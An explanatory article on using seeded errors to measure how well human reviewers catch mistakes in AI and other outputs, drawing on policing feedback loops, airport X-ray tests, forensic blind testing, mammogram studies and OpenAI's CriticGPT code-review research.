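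This drift can take a very long time. If the urn starts with many balls, half of each colour, the number of balls of each colour would typically have to grow more than a billionfold before the second area had 90% of them. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and older records count for less. In urn simulations with Oakland's figures, almost all patrols were going to the busier of two areas within 1,000 days, although sending 57% there would have matched its share of the estimated crime. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

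Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards a larger share of the records from places that police visit more. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on one day in ten in both. The records then contain 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dropping 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine for each. In the urn, if p is the chance of visiting A, and a and b are the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area, the chances of adding a ball become p × a × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × b × p for B. Their ratio is a to b. This is a variant of Horvitz-Thompson weighting, which divides 90 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1 to get 100 crimes for each area.

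When the researchers applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in simulation, its forecasts settled around the right rates, though they were noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one area, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, as Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that residents' willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. Lum added that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. But the result does depend on police finding extra crime where the software sends them, and the 20%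 figure was assumed rather than measured.

The best evidence from deployment comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas, which an algorithm chose on some days and a human analyst chose on others. The police were targeting burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but so much more crime occurred in those areas that arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

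Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the trial's original 2015 study. Several of its authors held a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. The arrest study acknowledges that it can't tell whether arrests were biased on both kinds of day. It was also a poor test for a feedback loop because the two kinds of day alternated at random in the same divisions, so crime that officers discovered on the algorithm's days could also have influenced the analysts' later maps.

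## How do seeded errors measure the reviewers?

A seeded error is an output known to be wrong, placed among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch it. Seeding lets an organisation measure how many wrong outputs reviewers look at and accept, which it can't learn from checking a random sample of unflagged cases, because that finds errors nobody has looked at. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office recommends a form of seeding that it calls "mystery shopping".

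Seeding errors requires fewer labelled outputs than rechecking real ones. An organisation can plant 200 errors using only 200 outputs whose right answers it knows. Collecting 200 errors from a model's real outputs would require independent labels for about 4,000 outputs if 5% are wrong, or 20,000 if 1% are wrong.

### Planting a wrong figure

The firm that collects emissions figures could use the Jelmoli table to find out how often its reviewers pass a value from the wrong year.

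1. Two or more people who understand emissions accounting read the table separately, without seeing the model's answer, and agree that the 2020 figure is 533.
2. The firm replaces the model's proposal with 869, the figure for 2019, because the model often makes this mistake on real tables.
3. The firm puts the table into the ordinary queue at a random position, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest.
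4. The software records whether the reviewer accepts or rejects 869, and any correction the reviewer types.
5. The firm restores 533 before anyone uses the figure or trains a model on it.
6. After enough of these tests, the firm reports the catch rate for each type of error.

For step 5, the firm has to keep a list of every seeded error and hide the list from the reviewers. If it loses track of an error that a reviewer accepted, that error stays in the firm's data, marked as correct.

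Step 1 can be difficult because the correct answer isn't always clear. Lyberg reports that some coders who received the same census forms twice changed more than 10% of their codes the second time. An item that experts disagree about makes a poor seeded error, because a reviewer who accepts the "wrong" answer may be right.

The wrong version should differ from the right one in a single fact. If the firm also changes the wording or the layout, it can't tell which change the reviewer noticed. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes this rule for testing how well chatbots evaluate laboratory results. The tester starts with verified data and makes copies that each contain one altered fact. The rule is hard to follow, and some of the five altered copies in Lavinda's own trial changed more than one thing.

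When asked for a routine evaluation, the chatbot in that trial found three of the five errors. In one of the other cases, it later identified a wrong unit but kept a conclusion that no longer followed. Lavinda therefore scores noticing an error separately from repairing it. A firm should do the same, since a reviewer may correctly reject 869 but then type 553, which is also wrong.

The firm should also plant control items, which are proposals its experts have confirmed as correct, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

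### From seeded errors to missed errors

Suppose the firm plants 200 errors among 10,000 real outputs, and reviewers catch 120 of them. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 60% ± 6.8 points,

or about 53% to 67%. To halve the width of the interval, the firm would need four times as many seeded errors.

Suppose the reviewers also correctly rejected 300 of the real outputs. If they catch 60% of real errors too, those 300 are 60% of all the wrong outputs. The total is then 300 / 0.6 = 500, and about 200 wrong outputs slipped through. In general,

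errors missed = errors caught × (1 − c) / c,

where c is again the catch rate. With a catch rate of 53% the reviewers would have missed about 260 errors, and with 67% about 150. The true range is slightly wider, because luck also affects how many of the real errors they caught.

The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones. If reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, then 750 outputs were wrong and the reviewers missed 450 of them, more than twice the estimate.

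Doing the calculation separately for each type of error can make the assumption more plausible. Suppose half of the 200 seeded errors were wrong digits and half broke the definition of a company's emissions, and that the real errors the reviewers caught divide as follows.

| Type of error | Seeded errors caught | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
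| Wrong digits | 90 of 100 | 180 | 200 | 20 |
| Breaks the definition | 30 of 100 | 120 | 400 | 280 |
| Both, calculated separately | 120 of 200 | 300 | 600 | 300 |

The reviewers caught 120 of 200 seeded errors, as before, but the estimate of missed errors has risen from 200 to 300. The overall catch rate of 60% was misleading because definition errors made up half of the seeded errors but two thirds of the real ones. The separate estimates for each type of error are less precise, since each catch rate comes from only 100 seeded errors. The number of definition errors, estimated at 400, could be anywhere from about 310 to 570.

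The calculation also needs a count of correct rejections, and the firm sees only the total. Suppose reviewers rejected 775 real outputs, an unknown number of them right. The control items offer a way to separate the two. If reviewers rejected 10 of 200 correct controls, the false-alarm rate f is 5%, and the share of real outputs that are wrong is

e = (rejection rate − f) / (c − f) = (0.0775 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 5%,

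or 500 outputs. But 200 controls don't determine the false-alarm rate closely enough. Its confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. At 3%, the formula gives about 830 wrong outputs, and at 9% it gives a negative number. The firm would do better to have an expert recheck the 775 rejected outputs. It still needs the controls, because they show which reviewers reject too much.

### Bugs in software and fish in a lake

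The method came to AI from software testing. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that a team could estimate how many faults remained in a program by adding some of its own. His model assumes that testers are equally likely to find added and original faults, according to GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model*.

In a worked example from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a page for a programming course, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 original ones. That is three original faults for every seeded one, so the program probably began with 300 original faults, of which 81 remain. The 27 seeded faults they missed are also still in the program, and someone has to remove them.

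Biologists count animals in much the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch 100, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of 50 includes 10 marked fish, about a fifth of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake holds about 500. Seeded errors correspond to the marked fish. The emissions reviewers rejected 420 wrong outputs, of which 120 were seeded. If the 200 seeded errors make up the same share of all the wrong outputs, there are 200 × 420 / 120 = 700 wrong outputs, of which 500 are real errors.

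Capture-recapture can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed when nobody has planted any. Suppose two reviewers check the same outputs separately. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so we can guess that the second reviewer's 50 errors are half of the total, which would be 100. Together they found 80 different errors, so they missed an estimated 20.

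Estimating the number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers gives too low a figure when both struggle with the same errors. Suppose there are 100 easy errors, of which each reviewer catches 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which each catches 20%. Each reviewer finds 100 errors, and on average 68 of them are the same. The estimate is 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147 errors, when there are 200. Between them the reviewers found 132 errors and missed 68, but by this estimate they missed only about 15. Seeded errors avoid this problem if they include hard errors in the same proportion as the real errors do.

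### Census codes and crowdsourced labels

Statistical offices tested their coders with known answers long before anyone used AI to label data. Lyberg describes the "master set", a collection of items whose correct codes the office already knows. An office can use it to decide which coders are ready for real work, and later to check whether their work is getting worse. It can also reveal badly defined categories. Statistics Sweden built a master set for the 1970 census to prevent errors, but found it most useful for teaching. Coders worked on it for two weeks before they started on real forms.

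A master set tests the people who assign codes. To test a dependent checker, who sees the first clerk's code, the office would have to write a wrong code on a form and see whether the checker changed it. In a study of checking in the 1965 Swedish census, researchers instead had real forms recoded. That method avoids doubt about whether the errors are realistic, but each form had to be coded three more times.

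Companies that hire large numbers of people online to label data often mix test questions into the work and drop anyone who fails too many. If a company picked its test questions at random from a machine's proposals, and 95% of the proposals were right, a worker who clicked "correct" every time would score about 95%. The test therefore needs a larger share of wrong proposals than ordinary work contains. In 2011 Oleson and colleagues, at the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower, described a way to produce such test questions automatically, by altering items with known answers to reproduce common mistakes. They also used the questions to train workers, by telling them what they had got wrong.

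A short test, such as one with two possible answers per question and a pass mark of 70%, will pass some people who guess and fail some who don't.

| Test | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a worker who is right 80% of the time fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 14 out of 20 | 6% | 9% |

Doubling the test's length cuts the first risk by two thirds but the second by only about a quarter, because a worker with 80% accuracy is close to the pass mark.

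### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted errors on a very large scale. Security screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of bags, but they see real ones so rarely that an airport can't learn much about their performance from ordinary work. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system called threat image projection, which randomly shows screeners fictional images of weapons and records their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

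The software adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, so the test doesn't replace the real check. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. People tend to miss rare targets, so adding fictional weapons should also help screeners miss fewer threats by making them less rare.

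European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people according to their scores. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the scores are good enough for such uses. They analysed 1,199,838 seeded images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport, where the system added a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags.

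Some images are much harder than others, so a screener who sees only a few may get an easy or a difficult set. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. They divided each screener's images into two random halves and checked whether the screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate as a first indication. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, experts recommend at least 0.8. On average over the four years, reaching 0.8 took 214 images per screener and reaching 0.9 took 481. The average screener saw 345 images in half a year.

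The results closely followed a standard formula. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, the reliability rises to 0.82 with 200 images and 0.90 with 400. The formula also works for shorter tests. Suppose the emissions firm divides its 200 seeded errors among ten reviewers, so that each sees 20. If its reviewers and errors vary as much as the airport's screeners and images do, the reliability of each person's score is only about 0.32. The firm can estimate the group's catch rate from these tests, but it shouldn't use them to decide whom to retrain.

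Scores became less reliable as the average catch rate rose, because they hardly distinguish good screeners from very good ones when almost everyone catches nearly everything. In the last half-year, a score had to be based on 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. They couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

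To see whether the scores predict success with real objects, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through security with prohibited items in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% catch rate to about 85%. Screeners caught more of the fictional threats than of the real objects, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many weapons will get through.

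Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms because the system had no control items. The system recorded which bags contained a fictional threat, but nobody knew for certain which of the others were harmless. The available records gave only the total number of bags that screeners had rejected, and many of these did break a rule, for instance by containing too much liquid. A different version of the system shows prerecorded images of whole bags, so an airport can include bags known to contain nothing prohibited.

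### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used seeded errors to compare human and AI reviewers. They asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, which gave the researchers a record of the right answer. In one example, the original program creates several separate empty lists. The altered program repeats the same list instead, so a change to one changes them all.

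The researchers also wanted the bugs to be difficult, so they asked the contractors to make sure an AI reviewer missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although they didn't strictly enforce this. As a further check, they trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, which suggests the editing left no obvious traces.

Other contractors, from the group whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Judges who didn't know whether a person or a model had written each review decided whether it had found the planted bug. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to review code, each found substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did.

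McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the code libraries involved. Some bugs were also hard to see. CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained largely on programs with bugs that contractors had planted in the same way, but ChatGPT also did better than the contractors without such training. The researchers acknowledge that the result applies to OpenAI's usual reviewers and not to the best programmers.

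They also tested reviews on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a rater had already noticed. These were less severe and easier to find than the planted bugs. They can't be used to measure how many natural bugs people miss, because a rater had caught every one of them.

Judges recorded whether each review included a problem that didn't exist. CriticGPT reported such problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. A review that lists many suspected faults is more likely to include the planted one, so a catch rate alone would favour reviewers who report the most faults. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors, with fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT's own reviews.

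According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. That figure is the share of comparisons in which another trainer preferred the assisted review, not the share of errors caught. A figure of 50% would mean that the help made no difference.

The researchers then looked for errors already in ChatGPT's training data. They ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Where it reported a problem, a contractor read the answer together with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

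The gap between 24% and 6% exaggerates how much CriticGPT helped people notice errors. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The contractors in the 24% group had also read an argument against the answer, and OpenAI notes that trainers sometimes make mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem. Even so, the 6% is evidence that some bad answers are accepted when only one rater has to approve them.

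The team kept its planted bugs in the training data because it wanted CriticGPT to learn from them. This was safe because each bug was labeled as a bug. Versions of CriticGPT trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect this was because contractors agreed less often about which review was better when they had no known bug to look for.

### Wrong ratings of teaching videos

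Seeded errors can also test reviewers when the output is a judgement of quality. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's ratings and reasons, scored their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own ratings.

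The researchers changed 34 of the system's 120 ratings by at least two points. They told the experts to verify the ratings because the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered them. The analysis excluded eight of the changed ratings, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because seeing the error required knowledge from outside the video, which left 26 seeded errors. An expert was counted as catching an error if they gave the changed rating an agreement score of 1 or 2.

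| Seeded error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| All 26 | 44% |
| Rating too high (9 errors) | 51% |
| Rating too low (17 errors) | 40% |
| Two points away from the system's own rating | 29% |
| Three points away | 41% |
| Four points away | 55% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the size of the errors the researchers planted. If they had changed every rating by two points, the experts would probably have caught fewer than a third. The differences between the rows are rough, because the 26 errors came from only 12 videos.

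As controls, Dong and colleagues used 80 unaltered ratings that were within one point of a reference score. The experts rejected 10% of these. A false-alarm rate of 10% is a bigger problem when errors are rare. Six of the 86 unaltered ratings (7%) were more than one point from the reference. At that error rate, 70 of every 1,000 ratings would be wrong, and the experts would catch about 31 of them. They would also reject about 93 acceptable ratings, so three out of four rejections would be false alarms.

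The researchers left out errors that required outside knowledge, so the experts could have caught every error they missed. The 44% therefore doesn't cover mistakes the experts had no means of checking. One video was wrong about when cells copy their DNA. The AI system detected the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they worked alone, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

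After seeing the system's ratings, the experts revised their own for only 21% of the seeded errors and 17% of the acceptable ratings. An expert who rejected the system's rating could keep their own, so the low rate of revision doesn't mean that the experts ignored the errors they caught.

On the 86 unaltered ratings, the experts' average error against the reference scores fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's work. These figures exclude the planted ratings and any harm those may have done. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the experts were rating the videos for the second time and no group did so without the AI. One researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which could make the AI look more helpful than it was. When Dong and colleagues instead set the reference using the experts' own first ratings, the improvement was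 between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

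## When do seeded tests mislead?

The catch rate for seeded errors gives a good estimate of missed errors only if real errors are equally easy to catch. Suppose reviewers correctly reject 300 real outputs, and they catch 80% of seeded errors but only 30% of real ones. An estimate based on the seeded rate would be that they missed 75 faulty outputs, when they actually missed 700.

| Catch rate used in the estimate | Wrong outputs | Errors missed |
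|---|---|---|
| 80%, from seeded errors | 375 | 75 |
| 30%, for real errors | 1,000 | 700 |

The firm knows only the first rate, so it would report 75 missed errors when there were 700.

### Easier or harder than real errors

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 airport screeners to rate the realism of 600 X-ray images to which their airport's software had added a fictional weapon. By their average ratings, 34% of the images were unrealistic. Some weapons passed through the heel of a shoe or floated at an angle above a flat laptop. Others were in implausible hiding places, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

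Riz à Porta and colleagues think unrealistic test images are easier to spot than real threats, so the airport's average catch rate of 88% is probably too high, though they did not measure by how much. The problem was mostly with loose items in trays, where 65% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. The researchers recommend putting more of the simulated weapons in bags but keeping some in trays, because screeners might otherwise watch trays less closely.

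Planted errors can also be harder to catch than real ones, which may have been true of the bugs that contractors planted for OpenAI. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors and 60% of real ones, a firm whose reviewers catch 300 real errors will estimate that they missed 450, when they missed 200.

One remedy is to use mistakes that experts have found and described. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers on medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, with notes on the errors in the flawed ones. The errors in one medical set are language models' own mistakes. In some other sets, experts or models wrote the flaws on purpose, which Recchia and colleagues acknowledge makes them somewhat artificial.

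The notes let a tester check whether a reviewer rejected an answer for the right reason. One clinician who reviewed the flawed answers in that medical set identified the documented error in only 34% of them. Testers who count every rejection as a catch would also credit lucky guesses and mistaken objections.

### More errors than usual

Planting errors raises the error rate, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more frequent. If 1% of a firm's 10,000 outputs are wrong and the firm plants 200 more errors, the error rate almost triples, to 2.9%. To keep it below 1.5%, the firm would have to spread the 200 errors over about 40,000 outputs.

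In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted mammograms at a hospital so slowly that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, a change they considered too small to affect the radiologists. The catch rate was 70% in ordinary work, or 43 missed cancers for every 100 caught. It was 88% in a later session where half the cases had cancer, or 14 missed for every 100 caught.

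The radiologists in the later session also knew that they were in a study, so the higher frequency of cancers may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher when the patients seemed real. False alarms were also more common in the later session (27% against 20%). This is consistent with radiologists reporting cancer more readily when it is frequent, but the increase could be due to chance.

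An airport's scores likewise measure how screeners perform while it is planting fictional weapons. That is the right measure if the airport always plants them. But a firm that plants errors for one month and then stops can't assume its reviewers will do as well afterwards.

### Recognising the test

Reviewers who recognise a test item as planted may reject it without finding the error. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence for the city's police, has slipped mock cases into its ordinary work since 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that analysts completed 901 of these cases by the end of 2018 and recognised 51 as mock cases, including 31 of the drugs section's 284.

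Small details revealed that the cases were tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and one set of fired evidence looked "too clean". A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar". She was right that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun. The staff who prepared the cases began to write more messily or with the wrong hand, and the police gave them drugs and guns that were due to be destroyed.

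If reviewers recognise a share g of the seeded errors and reject all of those, while their catch rate for the rest is c, then

measured catch rate = g + (1 − g)c.

If reviewers have a true catch rate of 50% and recognise 6% of the seeded errors as tests, about the share in Houston, their measured rate rises only to 53%. If they recognised 34%, the share of airport images that looked unrealistic, it would rise to 67%.

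The Houston figure leaves out any analyst who recognised a test but did not report it. To encourage reports, the laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card for each correct identification and charges a dollar for each wrong one. Hundl and colleagues say this made analysts hyperaware of the programme. The reports help the laboratory improve its mock cases, but analysts may also work more carefully because they are looking for tests.

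Tests can overstate accuracy even more when people know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on disguised tests than on declared ones. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (2025) describes laboratories that analyse a declared test sample several times and report the average, although they analyse ordinary samples only once. It also mentions anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work to concentrate on the test.

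A hint that something is wrong can have a similar effect on an AI reviewer. The chatbot in Lavinda's trial at first missed two of five altered facts. It found both after the user wrote that a teaching assistant had seen a problem, without saying what the problem was. The hint always came after a first check, so some of the improvement may have come from checking again.

### Disputed answers

A reviewer who fails a seeded test may be right. Hundl and colleagues attribute every unexpected result in Houston to faulty preparation. In one case, an analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine. The people who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

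If 20 of 200 seeded errors turn out to be correct answers, a perfect reviewer will accept those 20 and score 90%. An expert should recheck both the items that reviewers accepted and the ones they rejected. If the expert rechecks only the accepted items, the firm will remove the mislabelled items that count against its reviewers and keep the ones that count in their favour.

Experts often can't agree on enough test items. In the medical set of *FindTheFlaws* that contains models' own mistakes, they marked only 222 of 319 items as reliable, meaning unambiguous and ready to use. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for some decisions, nobody can establish the unbiased answer. An organisation can still plant a wrong date of birth in such a case, but that tests whether officials check facts, not how well they judge.

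The score also depends on how the tester counts cases that a reviewer declines to decide. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) report mock cases in which Houston's examiners compared fired bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. The table covers the items that were suitable for comparison and had a known answer.

| Truth | Comparisons | Right | Inconclusive | Wrong |
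|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 | 0 |

The laboratory accepts "inconclusive" where the evidence justifies it, so all of these results were satisfactory. If only definite right answers counted, the examiners would score 57% overall and 26% when the guns were different. The 26% understates their competence, because an examiner shouldn't guess about a damaged bullet. But a court told only of a perfect record would not learn how rarely the examiners ruled out a gun that had not fired the bullet.

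Neuman and colleagues deliberately chose difficult evidence, including bullets from a make of pistol that marks them poorly. They warn that "inconclusive" results may therefore be more common in these tests than in real cases.

### Errors that nobody thinks to plant

A firm can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. Suppose its experts misunderstand the rule for counting emissions from purchased electricity and have taught reviewers to apply it the same way. Reviewers could catch every seeded error and still approve this mistake every time. The experts might also plant a correct figure as an error, and reviewers would earn credit for rejecting it.

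Training on planted errors can create blind spots. McAleese and colleagues found that a version of CriticGPT, OpenAI's code-reviewing model, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. They suggest training models to insert bugs that look more like a model's natural mistakes. They did not test whether people who practise on planted errors develop the same habit.

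Flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer is especially hard to plant. *FindTheFlaws* includes arguments about whether a program is correct. Experts' explanations of the flaw matched the reference explanation 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. Experts may have missed the flaws, or there may have been several reasonable ways to describe them. Either way, a firm that plants only errors its experts agree on will tend to leave out this kind of flaw, which reviewers will also miss if they judge an answer by its result.

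Later events can expose errors that no expert recognised at the time. Some of the 50 cancers that Evans and colleagues planted came from mammograms that radiologists had read as normal one or two years before another scan revealed the disease. The emissions firm could also plant mistakes that its reviewers approved and a company later complained about. Including such errors makes a test broader but still incomplete. In the mammogram study, the radiologist who chose the scans had to be able to see the cancer in hindsight, so the test left out cancers that remained invisible.

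### Leaks, trust and punishment

A seeded error that reaches the firm's data does as much harm as a real one. Suppose reviewers accept 80 of 200 seeded errors and miss 200 real ones. If the firm forgets to restore the right answers, its data will contain 280 accepted errors instead of 200. Firms usually base seeded errors on their model's most common mistakes, so training the next model on this data would reinforce those mistakes.

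Houston keeps mock DNA profiles out of the national database by checking profiles against a list of staff and purchased samples. It enters the fingerprints for its mock cases only in a local database, under false names. But its record-keeping has sometimes failed. For 12 of the bullet comparisons, the section's manager could not work out the right answer afterwards because the testers had not marked the bullets with invisible ink or the ink had rubbed off.

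The hospital gave its planted mammograms fictitious patient names and blocked them from official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal finding on a planted mammogram learned that it was a test, so nobody tried to recall a fictitious patient.

Secret tests can also make staff feel that their employer is deceiving them. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part in the study but did not know which cases were planted. Houston's analysts also know that the programme exists. Telling staff that tests take place is more honest than hiding them, but it makes staff somewhat more alert. Hundl and colleagues consider staff support essential to their programme, but they report no measurements of how the tests affected trust.

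The consequences of missing a seed probably also matter. Airport screeners with low scores must retrain and pass a test before they can return to work. This gives them a reason to learn what fictional weapons look like. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners who look for flaws in the images may neglect real threats. A firm that punishes misses but not false alarms also encourages its reviewers to reject too much.

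Houston's laboratory has used its results to fix procedures. In one mock case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed that the box requesting a fingerprint examination was ticked, so the laboratory added a third check by the technicians who deliver the evidence. In another, an analyst captured only part of some text messages on a phone, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions for that task.

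### What a catch rate allows a firm to say

If reviewers reject 120 of 200 seeded errors, the firm can say that they caught 60% of errors of those types, at that frequency and under those working conditions. It should report the false-alarm rate too. To estimate how many real errors reviewers missed, the firm has to assume how hard real errors are to catch, and it can show how the estimate changes with that assumption. If reviewers caught 300 real errors, and their catch rate for real errors is between 40% and 70%, they missed between about 130 and 450.

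Comparing reviewers requires only a weaker assumption, that they are all given similar sets of errors and are equally good at recognising tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the airport scores can be used to compare screeners, because those who do well on fictional weapons also do well in a separate certification test.

A bad result on easy errors is more informative than a good one. If reviewers miss 40% of the errors that experts consider obvious, they will probably miss at least as large a share of the subtle ones. But reviewers who catch every obvious error may still miss most of the subtle ones.

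A perfect score doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. Houston's examiners never wrongly matched a bullet or cartridge case in the 143 comparisons that involved different guns. If those comparisons were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. Many of the comparisons came from the same few cases, so the true rate could be higher than that.

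## Which other safeguards exist, and what do regulators ask for?

A catch rate measures how well reviewers find errors, but the errors they have already approved stay in the training data. Other safeguards deal with that data and the models trained on it. Most need some labels from people who have not seen the machine's answer, and a record of which labels those are.

### Recording where a label came from

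When a reviewer confirms 533, the emissions firm could store the number along with the model's proposal, the model version, the reviewer's identity, whether the reviewer saw the proposal before answering, and whether they accepted or changed it. The software already has all of this when the reviewer clicks, so saving it takes little extra work. Recovering it later may be impossible, because an accepted 533 looks the same in the database as one that someone read from the table unaided.

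When the firm discovers a fault, it can use the record to find the labels the fault may have affected. If version 3 of the model often read the wrong year's column, the firm can have people recheck only the labels for which a reviewer accepted a version 3 proposal. If one reviewer accepted everything in under a second, the firm can remove that person's labels. Without the record, it has to recheck every stored label or leave the errors in place.

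The case for such records rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. But Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found that language models can appear to perform better on labels that people made with a model's suggestions. A developer who doesn't know which labels were made that way can't tell how much of a good score is due to the suggestions.

### Labels made without the machine

The firm that recorded 90% accuracy for a model that was right 80% of the time could have avoided the mistake with an independent test set. It would draw tables at random, have two people read each one without seeing the model's answer, settle their disagreements, and never train the model on the results. With 400 tables, the margin of error around 80% is about 4 points, small enough to rule out 90%. At three minutes per reading, reading all 400 tables twice would take 40 hours. The firm would also have to replace the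 set from time to time, because companies change how they report.

A sample used to estimate an error rate has to be drawn at random. Duolingo's language team had about 195,000 short texts with unreliable labels, and Gao and colleagues judged that relabelling them all was impractical. They relabelled a subset containing about two texts where a model disagreed with the existing label for every one where it agreed. This is an efficient way to find bad labels, but it overstates how common they are. Suppose a model disagrees with 10% of a firm's labels, and that 40% of those labels are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The true error rate is 5.8%, but a sample with the same two-to-one mix would show 27%.

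Independent labels can also be wrong, or follow a rule that nobody wrote down. Duolingo's original annotators had only broad guidelines. Gao and colleagues compared the old and new labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For labels about the speaker's gender, kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The sample over-represented disputed texts, so agreement across the whole collection was probably higher. Even so, a firm should settle its labelling rules before it pays for a test set.

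A test set measures one model at one moment. The firm can also have people label a fixed share of all incoming tables without seeing the model's output, and add those blind labels to the training data. In the earlier illustration of repeated retraining, the model has a 10% error rate even with perfect labels, and it learns every error in the labels it gets. The table below shows the error rate it settles at if the blind labels are always right and the other reviewers never mark a correct output as wrong.

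| Catch rate of the other reviewers | No blind labels | 10% blind | 25% blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| 20% | 50% | 36% | 25% |
| 0% | never settles | 100% | 40% |

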